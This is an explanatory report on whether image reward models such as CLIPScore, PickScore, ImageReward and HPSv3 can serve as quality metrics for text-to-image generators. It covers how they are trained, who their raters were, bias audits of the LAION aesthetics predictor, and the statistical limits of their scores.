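# Whether reward models can serve as quality metrics for generative models, and what audits of them should measure

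## How reward models score images and where the scores are used

A reward model is a learned function that takes an output of a generative model, usually with its prompt, and returns a single number. This score estimates how much people would like the output or how well it fits what the user requested. Developers of language models popularized the technique, and researchers have built reward models for images since about 2021. Developers of image generators now use them at almost every stage of their work. They also use the scores as a quality metric when they publish them as evidence that one generator is better than another. Whether a reward model can serve this purpose depends a good deal on whose judgements it was trained on and how developers have already used it before reporting a result.

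### From noise to picture

A text-to-image model, or generator, takes two inputs: a written prompt and a block of random numbers called noise. Most current generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. In training, the network receives real pictures with noise added and learns to predict that noise, guided by the caption. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, often over several dozen steps, while the prompt steers the process, until a clean picture remains. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) write the result as G(ε, p), where ε is the noise and p the prompt. Changing only ε changes the picture's layout, its lighting and the faces of the people in it. The pictures also differ in quality, even though they come from the same generator and prompt.

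*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts images with mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer against the truth. An image prompt has no single correct answer, since many different pictures would be acceptable for "a lighthouse in fog". A good image has to look appealing, match its prompt and be visually plausible, and a picture can meet one of these criteria while failing another.

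The older standard metric, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the statistics of a batch of generated images with those of a batch of real ones. It cannot rate a single image, and it does not use the prompt. A reward model takes one image and its prompt and outputs a single number.

### Scores for prompt match and for looks

The designers of CLIPScore did not have generated images in mind. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, wanted to grade machine-written captions of photographs without needing human captions for comparison. They used CLIP, a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, whose training data was 400 million images and captions from the web. Each network turns its input into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the version they used, which is called an embedding. Training pushed the embeddings of an image and its own caption towards the same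 direction and pushed mismatched ones apart. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings therefore measures how well image and text go together:

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Here v is the embedding of the image and c that of the text. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine, and the values generally ranged from about 0 to 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 stretches them to roughly 0 to 1. An image and a text with a cosine of 0.28 get a score of 0.70. To grade a generator, researchers use the same formula to score the image against a given text, rather than the text against a given image.

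CLIPScore is an alignment score, a reward model that estimates how well an image matches its prompt. It has a well-known weakness with word order. CLIP's text network can treat a sentence as a bag of words, so that "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" come out much alike. That is the example Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, use to motivate a different alignment score, VQAScore. Their method needs a model that can answer questions about pictures. A template turns the prompt into a question, such as "Does this figure show 'The moon is over the cow'?", and adds a request to answer yes or no. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes":

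VQAScore(i, t) = P("Yes" | i, q(t))

where i is the image and q(t) the question made from the text t. Because the method reads off a probability and not the answer itself, a doubtful match can get 0.6 and a clear one 0.95. Any question-answering model of this sort will do, though Lin and colleagues also trained one of their own, CLIP-FlanT5, in which the question can influence how the network encodes the image. Neither CLIPScore nor VQAScore learned from people's choices between generated pictures.

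The LAION-Aesthetics predictor scores how good an image looks. LAION is a non-profit that compiles open datasets of images from the web, and its best-known collection holds 5.86 billion images with their texts. *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper on that collection, describes the predictor as a linear estimator on top of CLIP, which means it multiplies each number in the image embedding by a learned weight and adds up the results. Abdel Magid and colleagues point out that the calculation doesn't include the prompt, so a picture of a cat gets the same score whether the user asked for a cat or a submarine.

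The predictor's weights come from human ratings in two collections, AVA and Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, according to *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023). AVA has about 255,000 images, which amateur photographers rated from 1 to 10 (*NIMA*, 2017). Simulacra adds almost 200,000 ratings of generated images. In both, people scored each image on an absolute scale rather than comparing two images generated from the same prompt.

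### Preference models and their raters

A preference model is a reward model trained on human choices between outputs. Four of them, PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 and HPSv3, appear often in research on image generators. They differ in architecture, but they differ more in who made the choices and what instructions those people were given.

PickScore's training data was collected the most informally. For *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues built a web application where anyone could type a prompt and receive two images. The user clicked on the better one or declared a tie, and the application replaced the losing image with a new one until the user changed the prompt. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) quotes the instruction as "Click the image you personally prefer." The raters were volunteers who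 had come to make pictures, mostly through social media, and they judged the results of their own prompts. The training set has 583,747 examples from 4,375 users. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, variants of Stable Diffusion XL, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, which was adapted from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on the users' choices, so PickScore multiplies an image vector by a text vector, as CLIPScore does, but with weights adjusted to fit those choices. A second, larger release of the data has 851,293 pairs, according to *FestDPO* (2026).

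*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used paid, trained raters. An annotation company supplied them, and nearly all had at least a college education. Candidates whose judgements agreed too little with the researchers' were rejected. For each prompt, a rater looked at four to nine images, marked defects such as malformed bodies, rated prompt match and fidelity on seven-point scales, and then ranked the set. Fidelity means that objects have their true shape, for example that a unicorn has one horn. Under the rating manual, fidelity and harmlessness usually count for more than prompt match, except when an image matches the prompt clearly better and falls only slightly short in other respects. The prompts and images came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of Stable Diffusion users' prompts and the resulting images. The rankings produced 136,892 compared pairs. The scorer builds on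 BLIP, a model related to CLIP, and combines image and text features before a small network turns them into a number.

Wu and colleagues hired 57 contractors for HPSv2, 50 to label and seven to check. Most were between 25 and 35, and none had special training in art. They ranked groups of images under written rules. They were to place an attractive, sharp image above a distorted or blurry one even if the second fit the prompt better, and to decide by prompt match when the images were about equally appealing. In one example from the rules, the prompt asks for a cat with two horns, and a clean picture of a cat with elf ears and no horns ranks above a badly deformed alternative. The training images came from four generators (CogView2, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0) and from real photographs, and five more generators appear only in the test set. Wu and colleagues also had ChatGPT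 rewrite the prompts they took from DiffusionDB, because users had added too many style words; around 15 percent named one artist, Greg Rutkowski. The dataset has 798,090 choices, and the scorer is again a fine-tuned CLIP.

For *HPSv3*, the successor to HPSv2, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) collected nine to nineteen judgements per pair, whereas the HPSv2 training data had one ranking per group. Raters had to match the reference verdict on at least 16 of 20 pairs that professional artists had judged. Their instructions were to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics, to "choose the one you prefer", and not to go by prompt match alone. The images include output from newer generators (among them FLUX.1-dev, Kolors and Stable Diffusion 3), some 58,000 high-quality photographs, and a large set of Midjourney images with the picks of Midjourney's own users. The scorer uses Qwen2-VL, a general model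 that reads images and text, instead of CLIP.

Close to half of HPSv3's 1.5 million training pairs come from earlier datasets: about 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 120,000 from ImageReward's data and 250,000 from the dataset behind HPSv2. PickScore was also trained on Pick-a-Pic, so when the two models favour the same generator, their scores are not fully independent evidence.

### From choices to a number

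Raters who choose between pictures do not supply numbers, so something has to convert their choices into a score. Nearly all preference models use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for the analysis of paired comparisons. It assumes that each output has a hidden worth r, and that the chance of one output winning depends only on the difference in worth:

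P(x preferred to y) = sigmoid(r(x, p) − r(y, p)), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a reward model gives two pictures of a red bicycle scores of 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) = 1 / (1 + 0.449) = 0.69, so the model predicts that a rater will choose the first picture 69% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

For each pair, the training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chose the first bicycle, the penalty is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the rater chose the second, it is −ln 0.31 = 1.17. Training then adjusts the network's weights to raise the score of the chosen picture and lower that of the other. The push is more than twice as strong in the second case, in the ratio 0.69 to 0.31. Over hundreds of thousands of pairs, the scores come to reproduce the raters'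 choices as closely as the network allows. Rankings can be used in the same way by splitting them into pairs, and a ranking of nine images without ties gives 36.

In the PickScore and HPSv2 papers, the penalty is instead a divergence between the rater's choice and a softmax over the two scores, where the first picture's share is e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)). Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^r(x) gives the sigmoid above, and Ma and colleagues give the proof that the two penalties are the same.

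Training methods differ in some details. Kirstain and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each image, which pulls the two scores together. HPSv3 predicts a mean and a spread for each image instead of a single value, and averages the sigmoid over both images' distributions. This is meant to keep doubtful or mistaken choices from distorting the scores.

### Multimodal judges

A newer kind of scorer, the multimodal judge, needs no such training on image choices. It is a general model that reads images and text and is prompted with a task and two candidate outputs to say which output is better. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of these judges, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the open model Qwen3-VL. It presented every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because such models tend to favour whichever output comes first. The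 strongest judges in its January 2026 tests agreed with expert raters more often than ImageReward or VQAScore did.

Judges and the other scorers overlap. HPSv3 is a general vision-language model with a scoring layer on top, and Hong and colleagues describe UnifiedReward, which fine-tunes such a model to output scores directly. One difference that matters for audits is that Wu and colleagues published a table of their raters' ages, while no comparable public record shows whose preferences shaped a commercial judge's verdicts.

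### Four uses of the same score

Reward model scores are mainly used to filter training data, provide a training signal, select outputs and report results. Kirstain and colleagues listed all four uses when they introduced PickScore.

Filtering training data was an early use of these scores. LAION used its aesthetics predictor to select a subset of 120 million attractive images, and the developers of Stable Diffusion trained on LAION's aesthetic data. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), an audit of the predictor, reports that companies have since used it to curate internal datasets. Reward models' own training data is filtered this way too. Ma and colleagues used their own aesthetics predictor to help select the photographs in HPSv3's training data.

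Generators can be trained on the score because there is no correct image to compare their output with. Xu and colleagues proposed a direct method called reward feedback learning. The generator runs through most of its 40 denoising steps, stops at a random point in the last ten, and predicts the finished picture from there. ImageReward scores the prediction, and the procedure adjusts the generator's weights to raise the score. The generator stops this late because every picture scores low up to about step 15, and the scores separate good results from bad ones only after step 30. In reinforcement learning, the main alternative, the generator makes several pictures, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

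Developers can use scores to select outputs without changing the generator. In best-of-N selection, a developer generates N pictures for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues tried this with N = 100, using five noise inputs and twenty versions of each prompt, some with added phrases such as "award-winning". A developer can also adjust the noise in small steps to raise the score.

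The fourth use, evaluating generators, is the subject of this report. The PickScore, ImageReward and HPS papers all recommend their scorers for this purpose, and HPSv2 and HPSv3 each come with a standard benchmark. The HPSv2 benchmark has 3,200 prompts in four styles, and a generator's result is its average score. On the HPSv3 benchmark, Kolors averages 10.55 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 averages −0.24.

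Nothing keeps the fourth use apart from the other three. Hong and colleagues list the rewards behind several recent training methods for image generators:

| Training method | Scorers it uses as reward |
|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | HPSv2.1, CLIP |
| Flow-GRPO | PickScore, GenEval (a test of whether the right objects appear) |
| T2I-R1 | HPS, an object detector, a question-answering model, a fine-tuned prompt-match model |
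| AR-GRPO | HPSv2.1, CLIP, an image-quality model, a prompted multimodal judge |

Most of these reward models also appear as metrics in other papers' results. Hong and colleagues tracked eight metrics while training a generator and used three of them as the reward in at least one run each, to show how a score behaves once it becomes the training target.

Ma and colleagues use HPSv3 both to select images and to measure the results. In their procedure, HPSv3 first picks the best generator for a prompt, then picks the best image to refine in each round. The average HPSv3 score rises from 11.59 to 12.84 over four rounds, but a rise was almost certain because the procedure keeps whatever HPSv3 rates highest. They also asked people to compare the final images with images the same procedure had produced using older scorers, but this doesn't test whether images from round four look better than those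 from round one.

A generator and its scorer can also be linked indirectly, through shared preference data. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) trains generators on the Pick-a-Pic choices and evaluates them on held-out prompts from the same collection. If such a generator were scored with PickScore, the same group of web users would have shaped both the generator and the scorer. The paper also reports evaluating on HPSv2, but the dataset it describes, with 25,205 choices from a Discord community, matches the one behind the first version of HPS. Readers therefore cannot always tell which version produced a result labeled "HPS".

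Wu and colleagues noted this problem in 2023. The first HPS had helped train an improved version of Stable Diffusion, and they gave this as one reason its creators could not measure the improvement with HPS and had relied on user studies. HPSv2 had played no part in that training, so it could serve as a separate check, and it showed a gain from 27.26 to 27.80 on animation prompts. Most preference models are soon used in training, though, and HPSv2.1, an update of HPSv2, is now among the rewards in the table above.

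The requirements for a score differ across the four uses. If a filter discards some good pictures, or best-of-100 selection returns the second-best one, the loss is modest, and someone will usually look at the result anyway. A reported score replaces looking at the images, which is sound only if people would judge the outputs of the generator with the higher average to be better, in whatever sense of "better" the report intends. This must hold for generators newer than any the raters saw, and when the images also differ in ways that should not count, such as a person's race when the prompt does not specify it. It must also hold after developers have trained their generators, or selected their pictures, to raise that score.

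## Quality, preference and taste: what a reward model's score stands for

A higher score for one image generator than another can mean at least four things. The higher-scoring generator's images may have fewer technical faults, such as blur or a hand with six fingers. They may match their prompts more closely. A particular group of raters, under particular instructions, may choose them more often. Or they may have more aesthetic worth, the kind of merit art critics debate. A garbled image usually fails in all four respects, so the differences between them are easy to overlook. Competent images often rank differently depending on which of the four is judged, so a single score cannot reflect them all.

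*Position* (Guo, Qian et al., 2025) reports that HPSv3 gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while polished AI-generated pictures can score 10 to 15. Few people would conclude that the painting is worse. Abstract art has no objects whose shape could be right or wrong, so fidelity in ImageReward's sense hardly applies to it. If a user asks for a blurred, badly lit snapshot of a birthday party and gets one, the image matches the request perfectly, but many raters would probably rank it last.

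Rating instructions often mix these meanings. Xu and colleagues collected separate ratings for prompt match and fidelity, but they trained ImageReward on the final ranking, in which each rater weighed all the criteria together. One criterion, harmlessness, also counts against images that cause psychological discomfort, so a convincing picture of a famine could rank below a bland one. Even labels meant to measure only prompt match can reflect image quality. In *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024), three annotators judged whether each image matched its text, and they were told to answer "bad" if poor image quality affected the match.

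*Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) reports that preference models built on CLIP and BLIP give low scores to richly detailed images of high aesthetic value. One likely reason is that CLIP and BLIP were trained to match images with text, so the preference models treat detail that a ten-word prompt leaves out as a mismatch. The paper instead uses two scorers, one that measures how fully the image represents the text and one that scores the image alone.

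### What it takes to show that a score measures something

Social scientists call something they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status, a construct. They measure it by inferring it from things they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied this approach to computational systems in *Measurement and Fairness*. In one of their examples, American health programmes wanted to find the patients who most needed extra care and used predicted cost as a proxy for need. Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less at the same level of need, and only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. The models may well have predicted cost accurately, but cost was a poor measure of need.

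Developers make the same kind of substitution with a preference model. The model predicts which picture a rater will choose, and they read the prediction as quality. Construct validity is the degree to which that reading is justified, and accurate predictions on new data of the same kind do not establish it. Jacobs and Wallach also call quality an "essentially contested construct", meaning that people hold conflicting ideas of what it is. They meant the quality of candidates for some resource or opportunity, but the description fits pictures at least as well.

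Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide the measurement of generative AI into four levels. For images, the background concept would be everything people mean by a good picture. The systematized concept is one explicit definition of it, such as "free of visible distortion and faithful to every object in the prompt". The instrument is whatever produces the numbers, including the rating guidelines, the trained scorer and the rule for averaging, and the measurements are the numbers themselves. Wallach and colleagues find that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. PickScore is a fair example, since it was trained on users' clicks without a definition of a good image. Skipping the definition also makes it harder for people such as illustrators to take part in the argument, because they would struggle to dispute a set of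 network weights.

The two most important kinds of evidence for validity here are convergent and discriminant. Convergent validity means that the scores agree with other, already validated measures of the same construct. A scorer for prompt match, for example, should agree with careful human judgements of prompt match. Agreement with an unvalidated scorer proves little, because two scorers with the same fault will also agree. Discriminant validity means that the scores correlate with measures of other constructs only as much as the constructs themselves are related. A measure of socioeconomic status in the United States should correlate with race, for example, but a perfect correlation with gender would show that something was wrong.

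*What makes a good metric?* (Ross, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of this sort on four measures of how well an image matches its prompt, all of which had already shown high correlations with human judgement. One is CLIPScore. In the other three (TIFA, VPEval and DSG), a language model turns the prompt into questions, such as "is the dog purple?", and vision models check the answers against the image. On captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, the three question-based scores fell steeply as the captions grew longer, with rank correlations between −0.45 and −0.94. The scores of real photographs with their own captions fell too, so the drop is not explained only by longer prompts being harder to illustrate, a possibility Ross and colleagues note.

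Ross and colleagues got a more damaging result when they had a text-only model answer the questions without the images. The scores were only slightly lower, because the right answer was nearly always "yes" or the first option. Random images did lower the scores sharply, so the measures do use the image, though less than a measure of image-text match should. The three question-based measures also correlated strongly with one another, but this is weak evidence of convergent validity because they share a method, and its faults would produce the same agreement.

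### The argument that reward models are not neutral

Abdel Magid and colleagues call reward models "inherently non-neutral value functions". Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

- **P1:** Every reward model is fitted to the judgements of particular people, or to captions that particular people put on the web.
- **P2:** Those judgements and captions reflect more than the quality of the images.
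- **P3:** Nothing in the training separates quality from the rest.
- **Conclusion:** The scores reflect the rest as well.

P1 is hard to dispute, given how developers trained these scorers. The choice of raters matters most when the generators are similar in quality. In Wu and colleagues' HPSv2 test set, raters agreed 93.1% of the time on pairs from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a weaker generator, but only 65.2% of the time on pairs from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. Different raters could plausibly have reversed many of the close choices.

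There is also good evidence for P2. Raters following the instructions above have to judge more than technical quality, and they bring preferences that aren't in any instructions, such as one for attractive faces. Captions have a similar problem, because they describe what the writer thought was worth mentioning.

P3 follows from the training penalty, which depends only on how well the difference between two scores predicts the rater's choice. If raters tend to pick warm colours, scoring warm colours higher lowers the penalty, just as scoring correct hands higher does. Filtering out disputed pairs removes careless clicks but keeps any taste that all the raters share. Ma and colleagues, for example, kept only the pairs whose "inter-annotator confidence level" exceeded 95%. If that means the share of raters who agreed, even 18 out of 19 would fall short, and only unanimous pairs would remain.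 P3 does not hold for every possible method, though, since developers can collect separate labels for separate qualities.

The conclusion follows, but it is modest. It does not say how large "the rest" is or whether it affects any particular comparison.

Every metric embeds values, as Jacobs and Wallach would accept. Even measuring a person's height requires a decision about shoes and hair, and standing height is the wrong measure for designing a wheelchair user's kitchen. A critic who thinks a neutral score was available is therefore mistaken, but reward models can still be criticized for embedding values that are hard to identify. Someone who measures height can state the decision about shoes, and a reader can correct for it. In a preference model, the equivalent decisions are spread over hundreds of thousands of choices, and nobody can tell from the weights how much a smile counts relative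 to sharpness.

A biased scorer can still be reliable for a stated purpose. Wallach and colleagues hold that validity always depends on the context and the reason for measuring. PickScore may predict well what hobbyists on the web will click, and a company whose customers resemble them may need nothing else. Some biases also cancel out. If two generators both produce conventional landscapes, a scorer's low scores for abstract art cannot change which generator wins. This objection limits the argument more than the other two. Whoever reports a score still has to name the purpose and show that the bias affects everything in the comparison about equally, and reporting an average HPS as "quality" does neither.

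Quality may, however, be just what people on the whole prefer, in which case anything else that moves the raters is part of quality and P2 is false. But "on the whole" requires a population and a rule for combining its members' preferences, and standard training settles both without anyone deciding on them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley–Terry training combines differing preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it wins across all comparisons. Suppose 100 raters compare every pair among three pictures. Sixty of them rank A above B and B above C, and forty rank B above C and C above A. A beats each of the others 60 to 40, for a total of 120 wins. B wins 40 comparisons against A and all 100 against C, for a total of 140, so the trained model scores B highest although most raters prefer A. The Borda count may be a reasonable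 rule, but it is a choice that doesn't follow from defining quality as what people prefer.

The user's own preference also matters. If someone asks for a grim picture, what other people generally like is a poor guide to whether the picture meets the request. So aggregate preference is legitimate to measure, but anyone reporting it should call it aggregate preference and state whose preferences it combines.

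A reward model's score estimates what its raters would choose under their instructions or, for a scorer like CLIPScore, how well an image fits the way people caption pictures on the web. The score is evidence of quality in any other sense only if someone has shown that the two are correlated for that scorer and the kind of images in question.

### An audit of the LAION-Aesthetics predictor

In the most thorough check of this kind, *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Jordan Taylor and colleagues examined which images the LAION-Aesthetics predictor scores highly and traced where its standards came from.

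Researchers commonly treat an aesthetic score of 6.5 as the mark of a high-quality image. LAION published its aesthetic dataset in several subsets. The largest has about 1.2 billion images that scored at least 4.5, and the smallest has about 625,000 that scored at least 6.5, or roughly one for every 1,900 in the largest. Researchers have used the smallest subset to fine-tune generators, and one group defined a generator's aesthetics as the percentage of its images that scored above 6.5.

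To see what passes the threshold, Taylor and colleagues counted identity terms in the captions and computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each term and the top subset:

PMI = log [ P(term and 6.5+) / (P(term) × P(6.5+)) ]

A PMI of zero means that a term is as common among the top images as expected by chance, and a positive PMI means that it is more common. "Woman" and "women" had the highest PMI of all the terms and appeared in 15,706 captions in the top subset. Terms for men, LGBTQ people, Jews and Muslims were rarer than expected by chance, while terms for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were more common. Because PMI is relative, terms with the same PMI can differ greatly in number. "White" or "whites" appeared in 9,617 captions in the top subset and the terms for Latinos appeared in 26, but both had a PMI of −0.95.

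The captions are weak evidence about the people in the pictures. Terms for Asian and African people had higher values than terms for Europeans, which could mean that the predictor gives higher scores to pictures of Asian and African people. Another explanation, offered by Taylor and colleagues, is that captions rarely say someone is white because writers treat whiteness as the default. The kind of website may also affect the results, since independent artists and photographers supply a much larger share of the top subset than of the full dataset, and they may caption pictures of women differently from online shops. The analysis did not compare captions within one kind of site.

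Museum records offer better labels. Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and only 177 reached 6.5. These included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. Two Japanese landscape artists, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of them. A selection of departments shows the pattern:

| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6.5 or more |
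|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor rates Western art above art from most of the world, which they call an imperial gaze. The table supports this only in part. European sculpture and decorative arts have almost the same median score as the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art, which is also Western, comes last. Many of these images are photographs of objects, such as a vase against a plain background, while the top scores go to flat pictures. Taylor and colleagues mention this as a partial explanation.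 Separating the effect of culture from that of medium would require comparing works in the same medium.

Their third dataset, WikiArt, avoids much of this problem, since its 81,444 works are mostly paintings and other flat pictures, largely by Western artists of the mid-1800s to mid-1900s. Realistic works generally scored higher than unrealistic ones. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the works that reached 6.5. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached even 6. Of the 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a painter of Paris street scenes, 208 reached 6.5, compared with one of 762 by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí. Nude paintings were among the lowest-scoring genres, with a median of 5.45, which fits poorly with the male gaze that Taylor and colleagues infer from the captions about women.

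They then reconstructed how LAION made the predictor from public documents, including an unlisted video they found through LAION's chat server. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor alone. He chose the model design "just from visual inspection" and the mix of training data by his "subjective taste". Besides AVA and Simulacra, the training data included a third, almost undocumented collection of 26,730 images with logos and other text, rated by 18 volunteers. The Simulacra ratings came from 294 AI enthusiasts, the 50 most active of whom gave 87.4% of the ratings. AVA images have about 210 votes each, but the typical image in the other two collections has one vote.

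The ratings in the three collections also measure different things. AVA's votes come from themed photography contests, so a 7 might mean "good for a picture of the sky", whereas the ratings in the other two collections are absolute. "AVA: A Large-Scale Database for Aesthetic Visual Analysis" reports that contests on themes such as fear drew lower scores overall, and that unconventional photographs divided the voters. Averaging the votes into one number per image therefore penalises frightening subjects and hides disagreement about unconventional photographs.

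The link between these raters and the predictor's behaviour is plausible, but Taylor and colleagues did not test it by retraining the predictor on other people's ratings. Nobody surveyed the raters either, and the claim that most were Western rests on the language of the sites and the habits of their communities. The evidence about the scores themselves is firmer. A measure of beauty with good discriminant validity would not depend this heavily on whether a picture is flat and realistic. Taylor and colleagues suggest that "photorealism" would describe the score better. That is closer, although a third of the top Met images are woodblock prints, which do not look like photographs.

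### Images that are not meant to be beautiful

The LAION predictor does not take the prompt as input, so its score cannot reflect whether a user wanted something ugly. Preference models do receive the prompt, and Guo and colleagues tested whether this makes a difference. They had a language model rewrite 300 COCO captions so that each asked for two to four traits that rating guidelines usually count as bad, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Ten generators made one image from each original caption and one from each rewritten caption. Each scorer then received both images with the rewritten caption. A large multimodal model judged which image fit that caption better, and its judgments agreed well with human ratings (kappa 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement).

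| Scorer | Picked the better-fitting image | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% | Images and captions |
| CLIP | 91.3% | Images and captions |
| GPT-5-Chat | 85.3% | General training |
| PickScore | 85.1% | Web users judging their own prompts |
| HPS, first version | 83.5% | Choices of Discord users |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | Trained raters, fidelity usually first |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% | Contractors, attractiveness first |
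| HPSv3 | 38.1% | Screened raters, not prompt match alone |

BLIP and CLIP, on which several of the other models are built, did best. The rewritten captions were therefore not too hard to understand, and training on preferences must have pushed the scores away from the request. HPSv3 did worse than chance. PickScore did as well as GPT-5-Chat, so Guo and colleagues go too far in concluding that reward models in general perform very poorly here. The ranking fits the raters' instructions quite well. The scorers trained on users' judgments of their own requests reward following the request, whereas the one trained on raters who had to put attractiveness first often does not. The models also differ in architecture, so the pattern is only suggestive.

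In a narrower test, Guo and colleagues generated a happy face and edited it to look angry, fearful or sad, changing as little else as they could. When the prompt asked for the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the edited face above the happy one 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so 96%, 79% and 95% of the time.

Photographs gave a similar result. Guo and colleagues selected 2,928 photographs from AVA with deliberate effects such as blur, grain and odd exposure, and generated a clean image of the same content for each. HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.90 points higher on average, even though the prompt asked for the effect. They also used HPSv3 to score about 10,000 paintings. The average was 5.86, which would rank tenth of twelve on the HPSv3 leaderboard, just above the generator Hunyuan-DiT, though the exact rank means little because the leaderboard uses different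 prompts. The low scores do not come from a failure to match pictures with words. BLIP gave the paintings and their captions a match score of 0.996, which fell to 0.086 when the captions were shuffled.

Generators trained on such scores behave accordingly. DanceFlux is a version of FLUX.1-dev trained for high HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. In about 64% of cases, the image it made from the rewritten caption fit that caption no better than the image it made from the original caption. It scored higher than FLUX.1-dev on happy faces (BLIP score of 0.61 against 0.50) but lower on angry ones (0.27 against 0.51). FLUX Krea, which its developers tuned to their own taste rather than to a general standard, followed the prompts for unattractive images best in the FLUX family.

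Guo and colleagues draw on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which a simple number replaces the richer value it was meant to represent, as a step count can replace health. They also suggest that users who keep receiving prettified pictures may adjust their requests to suit the model, which they call reversed alignment. They did not measure either effect in users. They do not regard the reward models as broken, since HPSv3 does what its makers intended.

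Guo and colleagues argue that most of the traits they tested are matters of style, though critics might call blur and bad lighting flaws. They add that some generators, such as Google's Nano Banana, handle requests for both pretty and ugly images well. They accept general taste as a default when the user has not specified anything, but their evidence concerns explicit requests, and for those their case is strong. A benchmark that ranks generators by HPSv3 will tend to favour one that ignores explicit requests for ugly images.

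### Several measures instead of one

Taylor and colleagues recommend descriptive measures rather than a better universal measure of beauty. These would measure how photorealistic or abstract a set of images is, and readers would decide whether that is good. AVA already had labels for 14 photographic styles, including motion blur and long exposure. Taylor and colleagues doubt that companies will be keen on the idea, because descriptions don't show which model is best.

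Some newer scorers partly address this problem. For *Z-Reward* (2026), annotators separately rated prompt match, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility, and the model learned the distribution of the ratings as well as a score. However, the procedure drops the highest and lowest rating for each image, which removes some of the genuine disagreement. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) replaces the single opaque score with a weighted list of written criteria. The weights still favour some qualities over others, but readers can see and challenge them.

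Taste can also be measured person by person. For *XPASS-Vis* (2026), each annotator spent about 15 hours rating some 650 artworks, fashion images and video clips, both overall and for nine emotions that art can evoke. Annotators rated twelve items of each type twice, which shows how consistent each person is. Without these repeats, a disagreement between two raters could reflect a difference in taste or one rater's inconsistency. The two explanations cannot be separated in the HPSv2 training data, because only one person rated each group of images.

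Scores with different names may measure much the same thing. If the same people rate realism and aesthetics in one sitting, they may give a picture they like high marks for both, and the second score will then add little information to the first. Developers can check for this by including images on which the two qualities should differ, such as a sharp photograph of a dull car park and an expressive but distorted portrait, and seeing whether the scores differ too.

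## What the numbers allow: rankings, averages and thresholds

Even a preference model that predicted its raters' choices perfectly could be unsuitable for some of the comparisons people make with its scores. It is trained on pairs of images for the same prompt, so it learns how the images for one prompt compare with each other. Published results often depend on more than that, such as a comparison between averages from different benchmarks, or a cut-off above which an image counts as good.

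### A free constant for every prompt

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that a rater chooses image x over image y depends only on r(x, p) − r(y, p). Suppose someone adds to every score an amount c(p) that depends on the prompt and not on the image:

r′(x, p) = r(x, p) + c(p)

The new difference is [r(x, p) + c(p)] − [r(y, p) + c(p)], which equals the old one. So r′ assigns the same probability to every choice as r does, and it gets the same training penalty. More data of the same kind cannot show which is right. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves the equivalence for rankings of any length.

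The two pictures of a red bicycle scored 1.2 and 0.4. If two pictures of a bowl of soup score 0.9 and 0.3, adding 2 to both soup scores raises them to 2.9 and 2.3. This changes none of the predictions about raters, but a cut-off of 1.0, which kept only one bicycle picture before, now keeps both soup pictures too.

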